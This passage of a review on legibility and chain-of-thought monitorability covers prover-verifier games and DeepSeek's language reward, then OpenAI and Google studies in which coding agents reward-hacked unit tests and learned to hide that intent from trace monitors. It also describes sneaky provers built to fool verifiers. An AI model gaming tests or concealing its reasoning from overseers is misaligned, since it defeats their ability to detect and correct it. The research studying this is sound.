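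*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains for a different property of explanations: agreement between two methods on the reasons for the same prediction. The developer decides how much disagreement to tolerate, just as λ sets the weight of the penalty above. If training reduces disagreement by making the model simpler around each applicant, the explanations may become more faithful, though the model may become less accurate. But the two methods can also agree on the same wrong reason, and then the lender can't use disagreement to detect the error.

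## Mathematics solutions trained to be easy to check

An opaque credit model outputs only a score, so a lender needs SHAP or a similar method to explain it. A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working, and a reader who can follow the working can check the answer without knowing anything about the model's weights. But training can make the working hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in 2024, along with how much accuracy a model loses when training keeps its solutions checkable.

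The researchers used grade-school problems. In a typical one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. The models came from the GPT-4 family and had received a little training on derivations written by people.

### Correct answers in unreadable text

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model with a reward that depended only on its final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training the text was largely unintelligible, though it still ended in the right answer.

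OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured the effect on readers by having 75 people judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgments. The judges were slower on the trained model's solutions than on the starting model's and made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model solved only some of the time, where checking is most useful.

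Part of the decline is probably due to length, since a long solution is hard to judge in 45 seconds even if it is clear. Someone with an hour might have done better.

### The prover, the verifier and the rounds of training

To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. In this game a strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. The main verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. It stands in for a human reader, who may one day also be weaker than the model.

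The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As the sneaky prover, it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Kirchner and colleagues call the whole procedure checkability training. Each round has two phases:

1. **Verifier training.** The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
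2. **Prover training.** Reinforcement learning trains the prover in both roles against the new verifier. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

Both models are then reset to their original weights, and only the collected solutions carry over to the next round. A trick that worked in one round becomes training data for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one.

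The reward compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Here is an invented batch of four, with an average score of 1.5:

| Solution | Answer | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | Wrong | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
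| D | Wrong | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution that scores no better than average gets −1, whether or not its answer is correct. The helpful prover therefore loses more for the correct but unconvincing solution C than for the wrong but fairly convincing solution B.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first, giving the verifier's score when the answer suits the role and a fixed penalty otherwise. Training went worse, and they suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, which let the verifier recognize which role wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. With this reward, a small classifier could easily tell the two roles apart throughout training. With the reward in the table, it could tell them apart in the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last.

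### Completeness, soundness and Theorem 1

The game aims at two properties, which the researchers take from the theory of interactive proofs:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier that accepts everything meets its half of completeness but fails soundness, and one that rejects everything does the reverse.

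In Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues prove that these properties hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its strategy. The theorem assumes that the verifier first commits to a rule for scoring solutions, and the prover then responds in whatever way earns it the most. The main idea is that any failure would give one of the players a reason to change. If the verifier accepted some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would earn more by writing it. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it would earn more by switching to a correct solution.

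The proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, so the prover can always produce a correct solution. A real language model writes partly at random and can represent only some of those functions, so it may be unable to solve a problem however well the reward is designed. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find an equilibrium, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks. It assumes that a correct solution always earns more than a wrong one in the helpful role, and solutions B and C break that rule. The theorem is a good reason to try the game, but the evidence that the game works has to come from experiments.

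"Correct" in these definitions refers only to the final answer. A solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct, even though the human judges were told to assess the whole solution.

### What checkability training changed

Kirchner and colleagues present their main accuracy results as a graph. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the figures as about 80% for the model trained on correctness alone and 60% for the model with checkability training. OpenAI says checkability training raised accuracy half as much as training on correctness alone, which would put the starting model near 40%.

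| Training | Problems solved | Human judging | Text of the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% | Accurate | Similar to human derivations |
| Correctness alone | About 80% | Nearly twice as many errors | Long, then largely unintelligible |
| Checkability training | About 60% | As accurate as for the starting model | Coherent, one step at a time |

On the graph, the judges' average accuracy lies between 65% and 85% for all three models. Errors that nearly double within that range would rise from roughly one judgment in six to almost one in three.

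The 20-point gap between the two trained models is the legibility tax. Training for checkability changed both how the solutions were worded and how many problems the model solved correctly, so someone using the checkable model would get different answers to some problems.

Over the training rounds, human judges became faster and more accurate at assessing the helpful prover's solutions, even though the solutions were written for a small verifier. The model had not been trained on human judgments of clarity.

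The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In an early round it wrote that 5 times 9 is 36, making Shawna's father 36. Two rounds later it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, then correctly calculated 5 times 15 as 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would miss that mistake. Human judges also found later sneaky solutions harder to assess, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study with only 10 judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have grown tired or learned from practice.

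The verifiers became harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers, using three different rewards, to attack each one. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round. These attacks don't cover everything a determined adversary might try.

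The verifier's size also affected legibility. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute rewarded nonsense. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover wrote a long string of phrases about "useful concepts" and answered 385 dollars. Provers trained with a verifier of their own size wrote accurate solutions that people found hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover of equal size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Another likely reason is that a verifier that can solve the problem itself doesn't need readable working.

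### Why accuracy fell

In checkability training, the model uses its working to reach the answer, and the verifier uses the same working to check it. Solving a problem in three ways and comparing the results may help the model, but it makes the solution harder to check. If training discourages this extra text, the model loses some of its working memory.

The reward adds to the problem by penalizing correct solutions that the verifier scores low. The helpful prover also shares weights with the prover trained to write wrong answers, and that training may interfere with writing right ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this interference as a possible reason why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

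The size of the tax depends on which model is used as the baseline. An earlier version of the model trained only for correctness was less accurate and more legible, so comparing against it would have given a smaller gap. Kirchner and colleagues also think their estimate may be too pessimistic, because a model could first solve a problem by any method and then write a separate justification.

The term comes from a broader idea in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay published two years earlier by Jan Leike, one of the researchers on the OpenAI study. Leike proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed at run time to make up for it. If a model has to write two solutions to match a rival's one, the tax is 100%. If a model solves 60% of problems at each attempt and its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will be right on 1 − 0.4² = 84%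 of problems. With a perfect way of choosing between them, two attempts would be enough to beat 80%. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems and the verifier makes mistakes, so the real tax would be higher.

Leike argued that even a 10% tax might be too much for a company selling a model in a competitive market. He thought a tenfold increase in compute could be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research.

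### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn an illegible solution into a legible one. Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's working in a form that a weak verifier can check.

Kim and Lee's decoupled prover-verifier game has a verifier and two translator roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee also define completeness differently, requiring the verifier to accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct, but not requiring every answer to be correct. A system can therefore have checkable solutions even if it can't solve every problem. Their theorem describes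 ideal players, as OpenAI's does, and shows that at equilibrium the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound.

For the experiment, they used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, as verifier. They trained on 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school problems, giving half to the verifier and half to the other models. After eight rounds, they tested the system on 1,024 new problems and compared it with their own version of the ordinary game:

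| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver on 99.8% of the test problems, so the legibility tax on accuracy almost disappeared. This agreement is not very surprising, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require the translator to end with it.

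In Kim and Lee's experiment, the ordinary game kept only about 27% of the accuracy gained from correctness training, compared with half in OpenAI's. Kim and Lee used much weaker models, changed several details of the training and stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round. They also point out that their ordinary prover could not work on a problem before writing its checkable solution, which may explain part of its loss in accuracy. A prover that could do so would be a fairer comparison for the translator.

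Whether the translations are easier to check is less certain. Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They report that the text generally became shorter and better organized, but in one of their examples it also left out a step. The problem was to find the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver calculated 126 for today and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the translator's version gave the 42 and the 126, left out the addition and stated "Answer: 168".

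The sneaky translator's final version had the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. The two texts differ mainly in the last number, so a reader has to do the missing addition to know which is right. The addition is easy with 42 and 126, but if a translator left out the decisive step of a harder problem, the reader would have to do most of the work.

With a solver that is right 57% of the time, the translator has to present a wrong answer in about 43 of every 100 problems. In the game as Kim and Lee define it, the translator earns more for making those wrong answers convincing too, and the verifier is the only safeguard against this. For their experiment, they changed the reward so that when translations of a wrong answer score above average, the most convincing of them earn the least.

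### Stronger models and harder mathematics

Reasoning models released since the OpenAI experiment are trained heavily on correct answers, which might make their working hard for weaker readers to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this on 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models. They cut each trace off at many points, gave each partial trace to a much weaker model and checked whether that model could finish the problem correctly. A trace scored well if it helped the weaker model throughout, not only at the end.

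More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the next most accurate at 70%, ranked first. The models differ in much besides accuracy, so these results can't measure a legibility tax the way OpenAI's comparison did. They suggest that the tension between accuracy and helpfulness persists in newer models but is avoidable.

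Checking AI solutions is also a practical problem for mathematicians. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research whose solutions are unpublished. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians spent two days refereeing its second batch. Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that they took hours to decipher. Referees noticed many citations for routine steps and less detail at the hardest points, much like the missing addition in the library problem. One organizer said a main finding was how hard the solutions were to check.

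The scoring of the third batch, in October 2026, took that difficulty into account. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a wrong proof could earn a negative mark, while a blank page or a result acknowledged as partial earned zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems and a system called ProofCouncil solved 9. AI systems can therefore solve much harder problems than those on which OpenAI measured the tax, and nobody has repeated its matched comparison on problems this hard.

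Rewriting a finished proof can make it easier to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that puts a proof into a more structured form before a model checks it for errors. Its test set contains 16 refereed proofs from First Proof's second batch, 13 of them flawed. The translator must preserve any flaws. If it repaired a gap without flagging the change, the new proof might be valid, and a referee would then wrongly conclude that the original was too.

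### Checking an answer without knowing its cause

Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness in the usual sense. The translator is instructed to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward checks only the final answer. A translator that ignored the solver's working and found a neater argument for the same answer would lose no reward.

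A person can often verify a model's claim without access to its reasoning. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random and checks them against fixed records. If one of 200 requirements fails, checking 50 of them has a 25% chance of finding the conflict, however the model made the schedule. Checking all 200 shows whether there is a conflict, provided the organizer makes no mistakes.

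But those checks would not show why the model chose that schedule over the many others without conflicts. The model might have given one speaker the best slot because of a stray instruction in an email, and the schedule would still meet every requirement.

In mathematics too, a clear and correct solution may not show how the solver got the answer. One solver might find the age of Shawna's father by multiplying Aliya's age, 3, by 3 and then by 5, while another has memorized the answer, 45. A translator could write the same clear solution for both, and a reader would be right to accept it. If Aliya were 4, the first solver would answer 60, but the second might still answer 45. The checked solution is therefore good evidence about this problem but weak evidence of how the solver will do on the next one.

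Kirchner and colleagues state that their definition of legibility ignores how the prover reasoned, and they argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That argument is reasonable when a reader can check everything that matters about an answer. It is less convincing when a model acts on someone's behalf, because an overseer may need to know whether the model was cheating or following someone else's instructions. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2024), a review from the month the experiment was published, described the faithfulness of reasoning as the more pressing problem, though perhaps a harder one to solve.

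With a separate translator, an overseer who wants to know what led the solver to its answer has to read the solver's own working, which training for correctness may have made very hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues still saw a safety advantage in leaving that working alone. They warned that training a model's reasoning to be legible could make the model more likely to hide its intentions, as well as less accurate.

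## Reasoning traces kept in one readable language

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose training included a reward based only on which language its reasoning traces were in. DeepSeek added this reward because an earlier model, R1-Zero, sometimes switched between English and Chinese while working on a problem.

### Why R1-Zero mixed languages

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between two markers. Neither reward depended on the wording of the trace. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the traces were hard to read and some mixed English and Chinese.

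In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of training that causes models to mix languages. They tested models on Chinese and English versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One model in the Qwen family, trained on human-approved answers, switched languages on 8.8% of the Chinese problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a later Qwen model that had also been through reinforcement learning for correct answers, switched on 77.4% of them. It switched on only 0.6% of the English problems, so it mostly switched from Chinese into English.

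They also tracked another model through its reinforcement learning. The model mixed languages more as training went on. Among its attempts at the same question, those that mixed languages tended to be more accurate, so the training algorithm reinforced mixing.

Some language switches have an obvious use. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. Other switches look less helpful. When QwQ got stuck, it sometimes changed language completely and often still failed to solve the problem.

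### How the language-consistency reward works

For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable example traces. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If the target language is Chinese, a 1,000-word trace with 800 words in Chinese scores 0.8. DeepSeek adds this score directly to the other rewards.

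The effect depends on how the algorithm uses the total. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. Here is an invented group of four, in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The format reward is the same for all four, so the table leaves it out:

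| Attempt | Answer | Words in target language | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 100% | 2.0 | +1.18 |
| B | Correct | 80% | 1.8 | +0.78 |
| C | Wrong | 100% | 1.0 | −0.78 |
| D | Wrong | 80% | 0.8 | −1.18 |

A correct answer in mixed languages still earns a higher reward than a wrong one in pure Chinese. But if the model gets the question right every time, the rewards are 2.0, 1.8, 2.0 and 1.8, and the advantages are +1 and −1, based on language alone. Without the language reward, the model would have learned nothing from those four attempts. On easy questions, the algorithm therefore pushes towards a single language about as hard as it pushes towards correct answers on difficult questions.

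The reward only counts words, so a string of random Chinese words would get the full reward. It also doesn't penalize a model for writing that it plans to cheat, so it gives the model little reason to hide anything.

### What the reward did to performance

DeepSeek tested the reward on a much smaller relative of R1, with 7 billion parameters, by training it with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps. The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy on AIME was about the same in both runs, but on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it was slightly lower with the reward.

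DeepSeek shows these results as curves and gives no figure for the loss. The programming graph's scale runs from 38% to 50%, so the gap must be under 12 points, and DeepSeek calls it slight, which suggests that it is much smaller. The two runs differ only in the reward, so the comparison is properly matched. But it is one pair of runs on a small model, and a slight difference could be due to chance.

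Comparing R1 with R1-Zero can't show how keeping the reasoning in one language affects performance, because R1 was also trained on the example traces and went through several further stages of training. R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) and lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%).

It isn't clear that R1 switches languages less often than R1-Zero. Li and colleagues found switches in 27.1% of R1's answers to Chinese problems and in only 10.9% of R1-Zero's, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. They think this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token. In their data, the share of tokens in the wrong language was lower for R1, at 0.38% compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero. The reward measures something close to this share, which a model can lower by making its switches shorter, even if it switches more often.

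### Forcing a model to use one language

Preventing a model from mixing languages tests more directly whether mixing helps. Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from using any English words while it worked on the Chinese version of MATH500. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 of the 500 problems, which is too much to attribute to chance.

On fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. The model was better at these questions in Chinese but still tended to drift into English. Li and colleagues then trained a small probe to predict whether a switch would help or harm. Using the probe to control when the model switched raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points. So mixing languages can help, but the model is poor at choosing when to do it on its own.

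The drop of 5.6 points probably overstates how much a model must lose by reasoning in one language. Blocking words repeatedly forces a model to replace the wording it learned in training with its second choice. A model trained with a language reward can learn other ways to express the same step, which may be why DeepSeek's loss was slight.

The loss also depends on the language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers told models to reason in the user's language. This made the traces easier for the user to audit but lowered accuracy, most of all in languages with little training text. It did help with questions about local culture. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that reasoning only in Korean clearly reduced accuracy. Its alternative, which keeps names, quotations and key terms in Korean and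 writes the rest in English, usually did better than either language alone. A Korean speaker who doesn't read English still couldn't check such a trace.

### Whether illegible text does any work

A trace that mixes English and Chinese is readable to anyone who knows both languages, including many AI monitors. Gibberish is a more serious problem. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined traces from 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' traces were more legible. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to write less legible traces, and harder questions produced more illegible text.

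To see whether this text mattered, Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This shows that the model needed something in the part that was cut, but not necessarily the gibberish. Suppose a trace has 100 steps and only steps 40 to 45 are gibberish. Cutting it at step 40 also removes the 55 clear steps that follow the gibberish, which may include the decisive calculation. A better test would delete only steps 40 to 45, or cut fully legible traces at the same point and compare the drops in accuracy.

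Deleting only the gibberish could lower accuracy even if the gibberish contained no reasoning, because each extra token gives a model more computation before it answers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that giving models the same meaningless filler text for every question raised accuracy on simple artificial tasks by as much as 13 points.

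For R1, there may have been little gibberish to explain. Jose had used a copy of the model run by an outside company, Targon. In April 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and a different company, Novita, and published the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026). Both versions answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the traces, with higher scores for less legible text:

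| Result for R1 | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If gibberish were an efficient way to reason, the version that produced it should have done better. More likely, Targon had set the model up incorrectly. Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that some of the study's claims lacked good evidence, but tentatively thought that the QwQ results depended less on the provider.

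*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes another failed attempt to reproduce the R1 result. It also found that GPT-4o, used as a grader, gave worse scores to traces that switched languages, even when the traces made sense, and to traces in which the model's reasoning was merely confused. Other grading models gave different scores for the same text. Some of what the original study counted as illegible may therefore have been ordinary language mixing.

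Two other tests avoid cutting the trace. Jose generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although more legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others. The person who ran the second failed replication gave QwQ complete traces and had it answer repeatedly from each one. QwQ answered correctly more often from less legible traces, but the effect disappeared after accounting for length. Both results suggest that the odd text isn't especially useful, but neither test removed only that text. Jose also points out that illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would have helped it more.

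Illegible traces do occur in models run by their own developer. The evaluation organizations Apollo Research and METR have both reported OpenAI models writing strings such as "parted disclaim marinade" in their reasoning. OpenAI doesn't give the public access to those traces, so outside researchers can't easily run the missing test.

### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Even clear prose may leave out steps a reader needs. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore score legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They used a language model as the scorer and found that several frontier models scored well on difficult benchmarks.

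Roytburg and colleagues replaced the grader's opinion with a test of how well a much weaker model can finish a problem from part of a stronger model's trace. They call this weak-to-strong legibility. The two weaker models they used have about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main score is these models' average accuracy over all the points where the researchers cut the trace.

Suppose a small model is right 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time after reading one, two, three and four quarters of a trace. The trace's score is the average, 70%. Another trace might leave the model at 10% until the last quarter, which states the answer and raises accuracy to 100%. That trace would score 32.5%, but it could be in flawless English and receive the full language reward from DeepSeek's method.

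Trace length doesn't explain why more accurate models tended to score lower, because adjusting for it only moved the correlation from −0.39 to −0.37. But the tendency is weak, and R1, one of the most accurate of the 12 models, came third with traces that ranked 11th for brevity. QwQ came fourth, even though Jose's grader had often found its traces illegible. QwQ may have scored well because Roytburg and colleagues used only correct traces on problems that all the large models had solved, and gibberish was more common on harder questions.

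They also checked whether the score predicts how well a small model can monitor a larger one. The small model read complete traces, some with wrong answers, and judged whether each was correct. On mathematics, the models with higher scores were also easier to monitor. When the traces contained the models' own mistakes, the monitor's F1 was 0.85 for R1, 0.63 for GPT-OSS-20B, and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model in the study.

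On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because the monitor had too little scientific knowledge to detect a false statement, however clear the trace was. Roytburg and colleagues suggest using the score as a training reward, but they haven't tried it, so nobody knows whether it would make models easier to monitor or how much it would reduce accuracy.

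## Penalising what a reasoning trace says

DeepSeek's language reward depended only on which language a model's words were in, not on what they meant. A developer can also reward or penalize the content of a reasoning trace, for example by lowering the reward whenever the trace mentions a plan to cheat. If a model writes down its plans before acting on them, training it not to write about cheating might also stop the cheating. In March 2025, OpenAI published a test of this idea on a coding agent.

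### A coding agent that stopped mentioning its cheating

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes experiments with a reasoning model similar to the company's o1 and o3-mini. The model received a partly written software project with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works, and had to make all the tests pass. It alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions, such as viewing or editing a file.

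At first, OpenAI only observed the training, using GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, with a simple prompt as the monitor. During training the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its tasks, and each time the hacking rate rose sharply until staff fixed the bug that allowed it. The agent's trace often described its hacking explicitly, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". A monitor that saw both traces and actions caught far more hacks than one that saw only actions, including nearly all the hacks the actions-only monitor caught.

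OpenAI then made the monitor part of the training reward, so the agent scored lower whenever its trace triggered the monitor. The researchers gave this monitor only the trace, to isolate the effect of penalising the text. They compared the result with a baseline agent trained without the penalty.

The penalized agent solved more tasks honestly than the baseline agent and cheated less often. OpenAI concludes that light pressure of this kind can make a model both more capable and better behaved. But the penalty didn't stop most of the misbehavior, and the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. OpenAI's announcement shows these rates as curves and gives no percentages.

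In one published trace, the baseline agent wrote that it would make the test program skip every test, and then did so. In another, the penalized agent wrote about possible causes of a bug, and nothing in its trace clearly indicated that it would cheat. It then edited a test so that the test no longer checked anything.

Anyone who looked at that edit would have noticed the problem, and OpenAI points out that the agent could cheat this way only because the monitor couldn't see its actions. That is some reassurance for developers whose monitors see both the actions and the reasoning trace, but less so when an agent writes 10,000 lines of code, since a bug is then hard to find without a hint from the trace.

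### Why the penalty can help at first

An invented example shows how one penalty can produce both the gains and the harm. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point. An honest attempt passes 70% of the time, and a cheating attempt always passes. The monitor flags 90% of attempts that mention cheating, 10% of attempts that cheat without mentioning it, and no honest ones. These are the average rewards:

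| Attempt | No penalty | Penalty of 0.4 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Without a penalty, the agent gains nothing by leaving its plan out of the trace. With a penalty of 0.4 or 1, honest work earns more than open cheating, so the agent has a reason to become more honest. But cheating without mentioning it in the trace earns more than honest work at both levels, and raising the penalty from 0.4 to 1 increases the advantage of hidden over open cheating from 0.32 to 0.80.

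Training can reinforce only what the agent sometimes does. If the agent almost never cheats without mentioning it, a light penalty may mostly move it from open cheating to honest work. The longer or more intense the training, the more likely the agent is to discover that cheating without mentioning it gets the highest reward.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sequence in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Each short programming problem had two visible tests and a hidden third that checked whether the code worked beyond the visible cases. The reward came from the visible tests and from a monitor that read the trace. The model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned to hacking, with traces that the monitor now accepted as proper attempts to solve the problem.

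The researchers first trained the model on a few examples of cheating to make sure it would try both approaches, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without that training. But a developer who stopped measuring at step 400 would have concluded that the penalty worked.

OpenAI recommends against strong pressure on the traces of frontier models, and urges extreme caution even with light pressure because it is hard to tell when a model has started to hide its intent. Following this advice means giving up the small gain in capability, which is an example of a monitorability tax. Some traces will also be unfit to show to users. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the trace before users see it, which leaves the original available for monitoring.

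### Google's small training run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quantifies a similar effect. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google analyzes a small existing training run in which the grader could see the model's trace. The run was not part of any production model, but developers have also accidentally graded the traces of some released models.

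During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many hacks a reader of the traces would miss. If the number of hacks rose in line with the solution features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model did not mention then rose from about 11 to 46. Those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of only about 10%, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. Someone who judged the run by those words would have seen a large improvement while hacking was probably getting worse.

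Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had hidden the traces from the grader. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which Google takes as evidence that pressure on the trace caused the wording to decrease in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise in suspicious solutions, because reinforcement learning often increases hacking even when nobody grades the trace.

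The effect was milder in Google's experiment than in OpenAI's. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks, whereas OpenAI's monitor missed nearly all of the hacks by OpenAI's model. The two companies used different models, graders and amounts of training, any of which could explain the difference.

### Rewards in conflict

Plenty of trace rewards seem harmless, and earlier studies disagreed about whether training on traces makes them less useful to a monitor. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for predicting the effect before training begins. To earn the output reward, the model has to carry out whatever computation leads to a high-scoring answer. The question is whether text that earns a high trace reward can also describe that computation accurately, and the framework distinguishes three cases:

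- **In conflict:** text with a high trace reward can't describe the computation that earns a high output reward.
- **Orthogonal:** some text does both, so the model can earn the trace reward and still describe its computation.
- **Aligned:** writing text with a high trace reward makes the model do computation that also improves its answer.

The framework predicts that monitorability falls only in the first case, and OpenAI's penalty is an example of that case. If hacking the tests earns the highest output reward, an accurate trace has to mention the hack, and the monitor penalizes traces that do.

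A reward for writing entirely in capital letters is orthogonal, because a model trained with it can still write that it is about to hack the tests. DeepSeek's language reward is also orthogonal, since a model can describe a hack just as well in Chinese as in a mixture of Chinese and English.

A coin-flipping task shows that a conflict can arise even when a model has no incentive to hide its reasoning. The model reads a list of moves and must report which side of the coin ends up on top. Suppose the coin starts on heads and the moves are flip, flip, leave, flip. A clear trace would record the states as heads, tails, heads, heads and tails, the last of which is the answer. Rewarding capital letters changes only how those words look. Rewarding each correctly recorded state would be aligned, because a model that gets every state right also gets the answer right.

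A length penalty can conflict with the output reward in this task. The model needs to keep track of the coin, but it earns more for doing so in fewer characters. The DeepMind researchers found that the text became so abbreviated that a reader could no longer be sure what the model was reasoning about. A gentler penalty might not conflict at all by the framework's definition, since a short list of states can still be clear. A developer therefore has to consider both what a trace reward targets and how strong it is.

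The researchers tested their predictions with several pairs of rewards on the coin task and on one in which a model writes code containing a backdoor, a deliberately planted weakness. The monitor looked for reasoning about the coin in the first task and about the backdoor in the second. Some experiments used ordinary reinforcement learning, and others used in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model's weights stay fixed and it learns from earlier attempts and their rewards in its prompt. Monitorability collapsed with the reward pairs the researchers had classified as in conflict and stayed high with the others.

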